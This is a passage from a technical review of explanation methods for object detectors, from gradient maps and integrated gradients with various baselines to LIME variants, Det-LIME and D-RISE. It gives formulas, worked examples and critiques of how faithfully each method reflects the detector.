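For the left edge, S should overlap more with the left third than with the middle third. If S covers 200 pixels, with 120 in the left third and 40 in the middle, the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.2. Gwon and Howell show the distributions as violin plots and report a significant overlap with the expected thirds for both detectors. They attribute the low values partly to imperfect outlines and partly to maps that highlighted features unrelated to the detected class.

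This is reasonable evidence that the coordinate maps differ from each other in the expected direction, but it is evidence about localization, not faithfulness. If the detector uses the kerb beside a car to help place the car's left edge, a faithful map would highlight the kerb and score lower as a result. A method that just drew the car's left outline would get a nearly perfect score without using the detector. The denominator is the area of S, so a map with one tiny spot in the correct third would also score 1. Hiding the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the predicted edge moves would be a more direct test of faithfulness.

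Research on explaining detectors has grown quickly since then. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad found 3,680 articles from 2024 that matched "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection", up from 1,910 in 2023. They highlight methods including D-RISE, BODEM and D-CLOSE, which hide parts of the image and need no gradients. The newer work on gradient maps discussed below mostly uses classifiers, so applying it to detectors is an extrapolation.

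### Flat responses

A network saturates when its output stops rising although the evidence for it keeps growing, as with the pair of skis whose gradients were close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random images and gradually brightened each one from black to normal. The classifier's top score levelled off for all of them, in most cases by the time the image had reached a fifth of its normal brightness. The softmax explains some of this, but the logits and the outputs of intermediate layers levelled off too, so using a logit as the target score helps with only part of the problem.

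They suspect that gradients become small once the network has learned a feature well and the image is far from the decision boundary. If so, the most confident detections, which Gwon and Howell selected for their test, have the least informative gradients.

An inactive ReLU causes a related failure because its gradient is zero, yet *Not Just a Black Box* points out that its inactivity can still carry information. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses a small network to show that hiding inputs one at a time does not solve the saturation problem.

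A near-zero gradient correctly shows that tiny pixel changes have almost no effect on the score, but the usual display hides this. Rescaling makes a map with a largest derivative of 0.00001 look as vivid as one with a largest derivative of 0.1. Printing the largest derivative next to the map would at least let the user see that the score is almost flat.

### Pixel noise

Gradient maps typically look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the dots appear because the derivatives fluctuate meaninglessly over tiny distances. They thought this was more likely than the network really depending on those pixels.

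In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) removed the high spatial frequencies, meaning the variation between neighbouring pixels, from the gradients of ImageNet classifiers. The filtered gradient predicted the effect of small image changes almost as well as the original, while zeros or random noise in its place did much worse. Most of the fine speckle therefore contributed little to the Taylor approximation, which is the main justification for using the gradient.

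Their remedy, FORGrad, filters out frequencies above a cut-off chosen separately for each network and attribution method. They measured faithfulness by adding pixels to an empty image in the order the map ranked them, removing pixels from the real image in the same order, and subtracting the average score during removal from the average score during addition. On a ResNet50 classifier, filtering raised the faithfulness score of the plain gradient from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. RISE, which explains classifiers by random masking and is the basis for D-RISE, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for the filtered gradient.

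These gains come partly from tuning, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximize the same faithfulness score, although on different images. A second faithfulness score, measured by hiding random sets of pixels, barely changed (from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient). The maps did become more stable under noise. Filtering had less effect on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks. Using FORGrad on a detector would require new cut-offs for the class, the box edges and the mask.

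Smoother maps aren't always more accurate, and the brightest point of a SmoothGrad map needs cautious interpretation. In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) trained a classifier to say whether metal or rubber objects dominated a rendered scene, then compared its saliency maps with those objects' true positions. SmoothGrad's highlighted area matched the objects better than the plain gradient's did (mean IoU 0.179 against 0.124, with random maps at 0.130). But its brightest pixel was on a relevant object in only 10.8% of images, compared with 28.2% for the plain gradient and 15.8% for random maps.

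### Checkerboard patterns

Some of the noise forms a regular grid because of the network's architecture. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain that with a filter of width 3, some positions fall under twice as many filter placements as their neighbours. In two dimensions the ratio rises to four. The backward pass retraces these connections, so some positions can receive much more gradient than others regardless of the image.

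The pattern can appear even when the filter covers every pixel equally often. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) apply a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a uniform 16 × 16 image with a stride of 2. The filter covers each pixel exactly once, so the gradient of the summed output at each pixel equals the weight applied there. The gradient is −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three, which forms a regular grid even though the image is uniform.

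ResNets, the usual backbones of Mask R-CNN, also contain 1 × 1 filters with a stride of 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that such a layer uses only a quarter of its input positions and sends gradient back only to those. Max-pooling has a similar effect because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the gradients lost much of their high-frequency content.

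The grid is part of the true gradient rather than an error. Odena and colleagues point out that the network is more sensitive to some pixels than to others, "for no good reason". Herdt and colleagues tested ways to remove the grid. One shifts the gradient at each strided layer by zero or one position in each direction and averages the four results. Another replaces all strided layers except the first with smoother ones trained to imitate them. This replacement lowered a ResNet34 classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 73.29% to 73.12%.

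The maps became smoother but, by one measure, less faithful. Herdt and colleagues ranked pixels with DeepLIFT, an attribution method related to integrated gradients, then removed the highest-ranked pixels first and recorded the score, which should fall quickly if the map is good. On average over the ImageNet classifiers, the remaining score was 11.8% higher with the replaced layers and 16.2% higher with the averaged gradients. They suggest that the original network depends on some pixels more than their neighbours. The replacement network may depend on pixels more evenly, in which case its map explains the replacement better than the original.

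They had more success computing attributions for a hidden layer than for the input pixels, with a hidden layer giving the best result in six of eight comparisons across four classifiers. They also made these maps for a U-Net, a semantic segmentation model, trained on tissue images, but reported pixel-removal scores only for the classifiers. The U-Net's early layers highlighted individual cell nuclei, and its deeper layers highlighted structures made of many cells. For a detector, a hidden-layer map would be less noisy but lose some spatial detail. It would be useful for checking whether the model used the ski poles, but poorly suited to finding which pixels determined the edge of the mask.

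## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients from a baseline image

Integrated gradients avoids the problem of flat responses by also computing gradients where the target score is still rising, on blends of a baseline image x′ and the real image x. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of input value i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂T(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

T is the target score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. With a black baseline, the blend at α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integral is the average gradient over all the blends. Multiplying it by the pixel's total change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, gives the amount of the score change attributed to that pixel.

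In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂T(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Jacobian saliency gives the input no importance. On the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in the input gives an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

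### The axioms and the completeness check

Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or a side effect of altering the image. They therefore argued from properties that any attribution method should have:

- **Sensitivity:** if the image and the baseline differ in one input value and have different scores, that value gets a nonzero attribution. A companion axiom requires a zero attribution for any input that never affects the score.
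- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to T(x) − T(x′).

The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the one-input network shows. Guided backpropagation also violates it. DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance because it replaces gradients with finite differences, which generally don't satisfy the chain rule.

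Completeness has a short proof. Let g(α) = T(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score along the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂T(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is T(x) − T(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. The proof holds if the score has kinks, such as those from ReLUs, but not if it has jumps. Sensitivity follows from completeness, because if the image and baseline differ in only one input, that input's attribution must equal the whole change in score.

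This gives the user a simple check. If a detection's target score is 0.97 on the image and 0.02 on the baseline, the attributions must sum to 0.95. If they sum to 0.90, the missing 0.05, about 5% of the total, is numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues usually got within 5% using 20 to 300 steps, and they advise adding steps when the gap is larger. With too few steps, the sum can miss a steep rise. If the score climbs from 0.02 to 0.97 in the first 5% of the path and then stays flat, a 10-step sum takes its first gradient at α = 0.1, after the rise, and the attributions sum to 0.

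The check uses signed values from all three colour channels. Many tools display absolute values, which don't add up to the change in the score, so the user should compute the sum before making the picture.

A map that passes the check can still be wrong, because every baseline and every smooth path satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight path by symmetry, because it is the only path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs that have equal values and play the same role in the function. But they also allow averages over several paths, which can give different answers. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues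 call the preference for one answer "somewhat subjective". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), later uniqueness proofs are similarly limited, because each fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

### The integral for one detection and one mask

The final list of detections is often empty near the baseline. Treating a missing detection as a score of zero doesn't solve this, because the gradients don't account for the jump from zero when the detection first appears. If it appears at the threshold score of 0.5 and its score then rises to 0.97, the attributions sum to 0.47 instead of 0.97.

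The target score therefore has to come from a frozen proposal or a fixed position in the raw output, where it exists for every blend. If k is that position and c is the original class, the attribution for the class logit z is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_{k,c}(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For an instance mask, the box B₀, class c₀ and pixel set M₀ also stay fixed:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂/∂xᵢ [Σ aᵤᵥ(x′ + α(x − x′); B₀, c₀)] dα, with the inner sum over M₀

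Logits can be strongly negative on the baseline, which increases the total attribution. If a mask has 1,000 pixels whose logits average 4 on the image and −3 on the baseline, the attributions should sum to 7,000, not 4,000. Integrated gradients is also linear in the target score, so the map for a mask is exactly the sum of the maps for its pixels. A user can explain the tips of the skis separately from the rest of the mask, and the two maps will add up to the map for the whole.

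Gudovskiy, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a box detector this way in *Explain to Fix*. They changed the code of SSD300, a one-stage detector, to return each detection's position among up to 8,732 raw outputs. To explain missed objects, they lowered the confidence threshold from 50% to, for example, 1% and looked for the candidates that best overlapped the annotated object. An example from Padmanabhan and colleagues shows why a fixed position is useful. After they removed the 80% of pixels that a map ranked highest, the related detector SSD512 reported no objects, but they could still read a confidence of 0.0029 at the original output position.

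### Choosing the baseline

The attributions explain the difference between the image and the baseline, so changing the baseline changes what they explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A low score isn't enough by itself, because someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero. Using that photograph as the baseline for explaining an elephant would leave traces of the microscope in the map.

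*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests a black baseline for object recognition. However, *XRAI* (2019) points out that black pixels then get an attribution of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a model detects black skis on snow, the skis get no attribution and the other pixels share the whole rise in the score. This is correct, since the ski pixels are the same in both images, but a user could easily conclude that the skis were irrelevant. Nearly black pixels are affected less severely. The average gradient is multiplied by 0.05 for a ski pixel with a value of 0.05, and by 0.95 for a snow pixel with a value of 0.95.

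With a **mean-colour** baseline, pixels near the average colour, often a dull grey, get attributions close to zero. If the model subtracts the mean colour from its input, an array of zeros represents this baseline rather than a black image.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared several alternative baselines on an image classifier. One sets every pixel as far as possible from its real value, so no pixel's gradients are multiplied by zero. But this baseline looks much like a photographic negative, so it still contains the object.

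A **blurred** copy of the image is closer to the ordinary idea of missing detail. Smooth areas hardly change when blurred, so the map highlights edges and texture more than areas like the plain side of a bus. For a detector, the blur also has to be strong enough to remove the detection. If the blurred skis still score 0.60, the attributions explain only 0.37 of the original 0.97 score.

**Random noise** has no fixed blind spot, but some image pixels will match it by chance and get almost no attribution. Averaging the maps from several noise images reduces this effect. The attributions then sum to the score on the image minus the mean score on the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains. With baseline scores of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12, the attributions for a detection that scores 0.97 should sum to 0.91.

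Expected gradients, a related method, uses randomly chosen training images as baselines and picks a random point on the path from each one. This avoids artificial colours, but Sturmfels and colleagues note that it needs more samples to converge. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. With a detector, a training photograph may also happen to contain skis in the same place as the frozen box. The baseline score is then high, and the map compares one pair of skis with another.

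The best choice depends on the images. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how well the maps for three classifiers separated annotated pixels from the rest. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Baseline for integrated gradients | ImageNet photographs | Open Images photographs | Retina photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
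| Black | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Average of two random baselines | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |

Random baselines did best on ordinary photographs and worst on retinas. These numbers measure localization, so they don't show which map was more faithful. Sturmfels and colleagues tested this by hiding the highest-ranked pixels in 1,000 images and measuring how far the classifier's logit fell. Baselines from training images and uniform noise beat most others, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test hid pixels by blurring them. A baseline may therefore score well partly because it resembles the way the test hides pixels, and the researchers did not identify a best baseline.

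For a single detection, averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline is a reasonable default, because every pixel differs from at least one of the two. *XRAI* uses this pair. It takes twice as much computation as one baseline, and the separate maps are worth looking at too. If the skis appear only with the white baseline, they were missing from the black-baseline map because of their colour.

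### Noise along the path

Integrated gradients maps are often speckled, and Kapishnikov and colleagues trace part of the speckle to the straight path. At each blend, only the part of the gradient along the path accounts for the change in score. They found that the full gradient was an order of magnitude larger than this part. In one example, the score hardly moved after α = 0.3, yet the gradients stayed large all the way to the real image. These unrelated gradients tend to be similar from one step to the next, so they build up on irrelevant pixels instead of canceling as they would if their directions were random.

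The completeness check can't detect this noise. If one background pixel wrongly gets +0.3 and another gets −0.3, the sum is unchanged. Adding steps doesn't remove noise that is part of the exact integral.

The blends may also be unlike anything in the training data. The score usually rises most steeply at small α, as Sturmfels and colleagues also found, and with a black baseline the blends at small α are the darkest. A map for a daylight photograph of skis may therefore depend mostly on how the detector responds to a nearly black version of it.

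Katakam tested the method on small classifiers and 8 × 8 images in which the informative pixels were known. When the informative shape moved and rotated, integrated gradients scored clearly highest, with a mean IoU of 0.540 against 0.225 for the plain gradient. When the shape instead multiplied a random background, integrated gradients scored 0.048, below the 0.060 of random maps. He used a black baseline throughout, so another baseline might have changed either result.

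Unmodified integrated gradients has performed poorly in tests on box detectors. Gudovskiy and colleagues compared its maps for 36 detections with maps from LIME and from a method that hides small patches, and found an average correlation below 0.01. The correlation was low partly because they were comparing single pixels with larger regions, but they also judged the integrated gradients maps too noisy to explain the detections. Padmanabhan and colleagues ranked four gradient methods on three box detectors by removing and adding pixels, and integrated gradients came last on all three. Combining it with SmoothGrad moved it to first place on EfficientDet-D0, second on SSD512 and third on Faster R-CNN.

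To reduce the noise, Gudovskiy and colleagues averaged the attributions within superpixels and gave each superpixel its own random brightness instead of brightening the whole image together. Their maps had a correlation of about 0.5 with LIME's and took roughly a tenth of the time to compute. When the detector missed a bus, giving it a confidence of 48%, both methods showed the car in front of it as evidence against the bus. This agreement is encouraging, but the methods aren't independent, since both used the same superpixel algorithm. Also, because the random images don't lie on one path, the attributions no longer have to add up to the change in the score.

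### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues kept completeness and changed the path. Their method, Guided Integrated Gradients, works as follows:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient of the target score.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the real image, and add their contributions to the map.
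4. Compute the gradient again and repeat until every pixel matches the real image.

The path changes pixels with large derivatives later, often when the score is less sensitive to them. It can therefore pass through strange images in which some pixels have their final values and others are still black. To limit this, the method forces the path through anchors, which are points on the straight line.

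On ImageNet with the Inception classifier, the guided path raised the localization score from 0.655 to 0.712. On retina photographs, the guided path without anchors lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector that doesn't use the model, but with 20 anchors it reached 0.863. SmoothGrad applied to ordinary integrated gradients scored higher than the guided path on ImageNet (0.773) but also fell below the edge detector on retinas (0.637), perhaps because showing small lesions requires sparse maps.

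Another of their tests needs no annotations. It defines the true attribution as the average over all possible paths, so a path that leaves an image, passes through two random points and returns to the same image should give every pixel zero attribution. Over 10,000 such loops, the guided method's squared error was 19% to 28% of the straight path's, depending on the classifier.

Each guided step depends on the previous gradient, so the software can't process one image's steps as a batch. This makes the method slower on a detector, but it would avoid the batching fault in the Captum case.

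### Spectral Integrated Gradients

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose the path from the image alone. They treat each colour channel of x − x′ as a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which splits it into a sum of simple patterns:

x − x′ = Σⱼ σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each pattern combines one vertical profile uⱼ with one horizontal profile vⱼ, and σⱼ is its strength. Strong patterns usually carry the broad layout of a photograph, while weak ones carry texture and noise. The straight path fades in all the patterns together. The spectral path starts fading in pattern j at α = 0.6(1 − σⱼ/σ₁) and finishes after α increases by 0.4. The strongest pattern therefore fades in between 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between about 0.6 and 1. As a result, the classifier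 usually receives a recognizable object before fine texture appears.

Kim and colleagues used the same kind of faithfulness score as Muzellec and colleagues, based on adding and removing the highest-ranked pixels. Higher is better. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
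| From blurred to sharp | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path takes slightly longer to compute, 1.21 seconds per image against 1.05 for the straight line. The spectral path also did best in a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, in which the highlighted pixels were removed and the classifier was retrained without them. With half the pixels removed, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any other method.

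The spectral path wasn't always the best: on photographs of pets with ResNet18, the blurred path beat it (0.546 against 0.521). On flowers with VGG16, the spectral path barely improved on the straight line (0.322 against 0.318). A black pixel can take other values partway along the spectral path, so a black baseline doesn't force that pixel's attribution to zero. But the map still depends on a fixed baseline, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation.

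All these tests used classifiers, which are usually given photographs of one prominent object. In an image given to a detector, a distant skier contributes little to the strongest patterns and may appear only late in the path, along with the texture of the snow. Decomposing only the area around the box might help, but the path would then have to handle the rest of the image separately.

### SAM-Sode: cleaning up the map with a segmentation model

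Tan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-Sode*, worked with objects that are small even for object detection. They built a dataset of bacteria filmed against electronic circuitry, with 2,524 images and 57,472 annotated boxes, or about 23 per image. They also used 1,802 images from AGAR, a public set of agar plate photographs. On such images, integrated gradients produced scattered dots that were hard to relate to the shape of a bacterium.

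Their system first runs SR-TOD, a box detector for tiny objects. It then computes integrated gradients for one detection's confidence score in 30 steps and keeps only the pixels inside that detection's box. Next, it prompts SAM 3 with each highlighted point and the predicted box. SAM 3 segments the object in 10 random crops around the box, each 20 times the target's area, and the system keeps the region common to all 10 masks.

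The system then uses two scores to decide whether to keep the point in the map. The first is the IoU between the annotated box and the smallest box around the mask. The second is higher when the mask's brightness differs clearly from its surroundings and lower when any part of the mask falls outside the annotated box. The system rescales both scores for each object and keeps the points that exceed 0.3 on the first and 0.4 on the second.

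In the published examples, the remaining points follow the outlines of the bacteria more closely than the raw maps do. Tan and colleagues also filtered Grad-CAM heatmaps this way, which removed false highlights in the corners of boxes. They report no faithfulness scores before and after filtering, so the evidence for improvement is visual.

The outlines come from SAM 3, a model that played no part in the detection. Suppose the detector recognized a bacterium partly from a circuit line beside it. The raw map could show this, but the filter would tend to delete those points because SAM 3's mask for them would match the bacterium poorly. The cleaned map would look more convincing while hiding the detector's mistake. Filtering also breaks completeness. If the raw attributions sum to 0.95 and those left after filtering sum to 0.40, the cleaned map omits more than half of the change in the score.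 Because both scores use the annotated box, the published filter can't run on an image without an annotation.

SAM-Sode is therefore more useful for presenting a map than for checking a detector. Showing the raw map beside the cleaned one, with the sum of the deleted attributions, would let a user see how much evidence the filter removed.

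## LIME: hiding regions and fitting a linear model

LIME needs no gradients or other internals, so it can explain a detector that the user can reach only through a web service. However, it has to run the model many times, and it produces a coarser map than gradient methods do.

### The algorithm

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default version for image classifiers. With the target score T of one detection in place of a class probability, the steps are:

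1. Cut the image into d superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups nearby pixels of similar colour, and gave about 100 regions in their experiments.
2. Keep or hide each superpixel at random, with equal probability. Fill the hidden ones with their own average colour.
3. Run the model on the altered image, match the detection to the original one, and record T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for n altered images, 1,000 by default.
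5. Give each altered image a weight π, which is larger the more of the original it shows.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts T from the pattern of kept and hidden superpixels.

Let zᵢⱼ be 1 if altered image i shows superpixel j, and 0 if it hides it. The fit finds the intercept β₀ and the coefficients βⱼ that minimize

Σᵢ πᵢ (Tᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The sum over i is the weighted squared error of the predictions. The penalty λ Σⱼ βⱼ² discourages large coefficients, but at the default λ = 1 it has little effect with 1,000 images and 100 superpixels. The usual display highlights the superpixels with the five largest positive coefficients.

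If h is the fraction of superpixels that an altered image hides, its default weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − h))² / (2 · 0.25²))

The weight is 0.98 when the image hides a tenth of the superpixels, 0.50 when it hides half and 0.02 when it hides nine tenths. In practice the weights vary much less, because with 100 superpixels and equal odds of hiding or keeping each one, about 95% of the altered images hide between 40 and 60 superpixels and have weights between 0.67 and 0.34. With these settings, LIME mostly describes the model's behaviour on images with about half of their content missing, although it is supposed to explain behaviour close to the original image.

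The original method in *Why Should I Trust You?* differs in two ways. It also draws the number of kept superpixels at random, so some altered images are much closer to the original photograph. It then fits coefficients only for a small number of selected superpixels, 10 in the paper's image example. Explaining one prediction of the Inception classifier took about 10 minutes in 2016. For a detector, one set of altered images can be used to explain every detection in the photograph, because the user can record a separate target score for each.

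### What a coefficient means

With many altered images of equal weight, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for a coefficient reduces to a difference between two averages:

βⱼ = mean of T with superpixel j shown − mean of T with superpixel j hidden

If the skis score 0.62 on average when their tips are visible and 0.40 when they are hidden, the tips get a coefficient of 0.22. This is an average over images with other regions hidden at random, so hiding only the tips in the original photograph could have a very different effect.

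The coefficients don't have to add up to the change in the score, so LIME has no completeness check. Garreau and Mardaoui analyzed a simple detector that outputs 1 if a shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). If it covers one superpixel, the coefficient is about 1. If it covers four, each gets about 1/8, and the total is only about 1/2 even though the score still rises from 0 to 1. An object that the segmentation algorithm cuts into many superpixels can therefore look unimportant even when every one of them is essential.

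### SODEx: a classifier for one detection

LIME requires a model that returns one score per image. *Surrogate Object Detection Explainer (SODEx) with YOLOv4 and LIME* (Sejr, Schneider-Kamp and Ayoub, 2021) wraps the detector in a binary classifier that predicts whether an image still contains a particular detection. The wrapper matches detections by IoU, with a threshold of 0.4, and returns the class score of the match, or zero if there is none. LIME then explains the wrapper like any other classifier.

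SODEx uses the IoU only to select the box, not to compute the score, so it explains the class given the box's position. If hiding a region shrinks the box until its IoU is 0.45 but leaves the class score at 0.9, SODEx records no loss.

Sejr and colleagues trained YOLOv4 to detect people in COCO images and inspected the explanations of the 200 highest-scoring detections. Most of the positive evidence lay on the person. Arms and legs often mattered, heads less often. In one image, a second person standing behind the first counted against the detection. Contrary to their expectations, they found no sign that objects such as bicycles supported the detection of a person.

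That is weak evidence against reliance on context. They kept only images in which a person filled between a third and two thirds of the area, which leaves little room for context. They also compared the average absolute attribution of pixels inside the box with the average outside. A small but influential object outside the box barely raises that average, because the rest of the background dilutes it. Even so, the average is slightly higher outside the box in one of their four published examples (a ratio of 0.99), although they report that this happened for no detection in the test set.

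### Det-LIME: confidence and overlap in one score

Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*, adapted LIME to drone photographs with many animals in each. Their method, from September 2026, uses a different superpixel algorithm, SLIC, and a score that includes the box. For an original detection i with box bᵢ, the score on an altered image is

sᵢ = wᵢ · maxⱼ [min(pⱼ, 0.95) · (0.7 + 0.3 · IoU(bᵢ, bⱼ))]

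Here j indexes the new detections of the same class whose IoU with bᵢ exceeds a threshold, pⱼ is the confidence of detection j, and wᵢ is a weight for the animal. If no detection matches, the score is zero.

With a weight of 1, a detection with a confidence of 0.98 scores 0.95 if its box does not move. If the box shifts until the IoU is 0.5, the score is 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81, whereas multiplying confidence by IoU would give 0.49. The formula therefore penalizes a shifted box much less than a loss of confidence. Because of the cap, a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 leaves the score unchanged. Zhou and colleagues chose these constants after pilot runs.

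For an instance segmentation model, the natural change is to replace the box IoU with the IoU of the two masks:

sᵢ = wᵢ · maxⱼ [min(pⱼ, 0.95) · (0.7 + 0.3 · IoU(Mᵢ, Mⱼ))]

The matching threshold should use the mask IoU too. Two skiers, one behind the other, can have boxes that overlap heavily but masks that don't overlap, so comparing masks would prevent many wrong matches. Thin objects need a lower threshold, though. If a ski is 5 pixels wide and its mask moves 2 pixels sideways, the IoU is only 3/7.

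Hiding part of an object can also lower the mask IoU only because those pixels are hidden. If the alteration hides a fifth of the skier and the new mask leaves that part out, the IoU falls to 0.8. Large superpixels inside the object would then get some attribution for their size alone. Computing the IoU over only the pixels that remain visible avoids this. Zhou and colleagues tested only box detectors, so the mask version is an untested proposal.

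#### The seal and penguin results

The tests used a Faster R-CNN trained on harbour seals and a YOLOv9 trained on penguins. They compared methods including plain LIME and two variants, S-LIME and DLIME, meant to make its results more repeatable. One measure was the share of pixels at or above 0.3 of the map's maximum that fell inside the annotated box. The other was how often the map's brightest pixel fell inside the box.

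Det-LIME's brightest pixel was inside the box for 92.4% of all seals and 82.2% of all penguins. The highest figures among the other methods were 31.3% and 4.4%. But the other methods made only one map per image, for the most confident detection, and the researchers graded that map against every animal in the image. The penguin test set has about eight penguins per image, so those methods were bound to score low.

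Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on the same animals, 75 seals and 279 penguins:

| Method | Seals: bright pixels inside | Seals: brightest pixel inside | Penguins: bright pixels inside | Penguins: brightest pixel inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 22.14% | 25.33% | 29.55% | 27.96% |
| S-LIME | 36.32% | 22.67% | 35.11% | 28.67% |
| DLIME | 37.26% | 52.00% | 40.15% | 36.20% |
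| Det-LIME | 52.34% | 96.00% | 39.79% | 98.92% |

For penguins, DLIME did slightly better than Det-LIME on the share of bright pixels. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between animals, so the two are effectively tied on this measure.

Part of Det-LIME's lead elsewhere comes from its design. After fitting the linear model, it multiplies each superpixel's coefficient by the fraction of the superpixel inside the predicted box, and by a factor that falls with distance from the box's centre, from 1 at the centre to 0.22 at a corner. This weighting favours regions inside the predicted box, and the test measures whether the map falls inside the annotated box, which is nearly the same.

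A method that ignored the detector's behaviour and drew only the distance factor around the centre of each box would almost always have its brightest pixel inside. If the box is square and matches the annotation, about 90% of the bright pixels would be inside too, well above Det-LIME's 52%. A control that kept this geometry but shuffled the coefficients would show how much of the score comes from LIME. Zhou and colleagues leave testing the components separately to future work, along with hiding the highlighted regions to measure the effect on the detector.

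The geometry also means that a superpixel wholly outside the box gets zero, even if hiding it removes the detection. In one image the detector mistook black ice for a seal, and the map highlighted dark, high-contrast texture inside the false box. That texture is a plausible explanation, but the map could not have shown a cause outside the box.

As the formulas are written, Det-LIME also sums the scores of all the animals and fits a single set of coefficients to the total, so only the geometry distinguishes one seal's map from another's. Fitting a separate linear model to each animal's score sᵢ would give per-animal coefficients without running the detector again. These raw coefficients would be more informative than the finished map for checking whether a detector relies on context.

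### D-RISE: random masks without superpixels

D-RISE, from *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, is the method for detectors most similar to LIME. It also hides random parts of the image and records the effect, but it uses neither superpixels nor a linear model. To make a mask, it fills a 16 × 16 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cuts out an image-sized piece at a random offset, so the hidden patches have soft edges and a different position each time.

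For each masked image, D-RISE compares the target detection t with every candidate j, using a variant of the combined score described earlier:

s(t, j) = IoU(Bₜ, Bⱼ) · cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) · Oⱼ

As before, B is the box and O is the object confidence. The new cosine term compares the two lists of class probabilities P and is 1 when they have the same proportions. The mask's score S is the highest similarity, and the map is the sum of all the masks, each multiplied by its score. A pixel is bright if the detection tended to remain when that pixel was visible.

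The cosine ignores the overall size of the probabilities. A candidate with 0.9 for skis and 0.1 for snowboard gets the same value as one with 0.09 and 0.01. The factor O normally makes up for this, but some detectors have independent class scores and no separate object confidence. For those, the class score itself should replace O.

All the scores are positive, so unlike LIME, the map can't use negative scores to mark evidence against a detection. Irrelevant pixels also score above zero, because the detection survives some masks whether or not those pixels are visible. They form a uniform background that the display has to subtract.

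The standard setting is 5,000 masks. In 2020, explaining all the detections in an image with this setting took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre processor. The user can supply any box and class as the target, including those of an object that the detector missed.

#### What D-RISE found in COCO detectors

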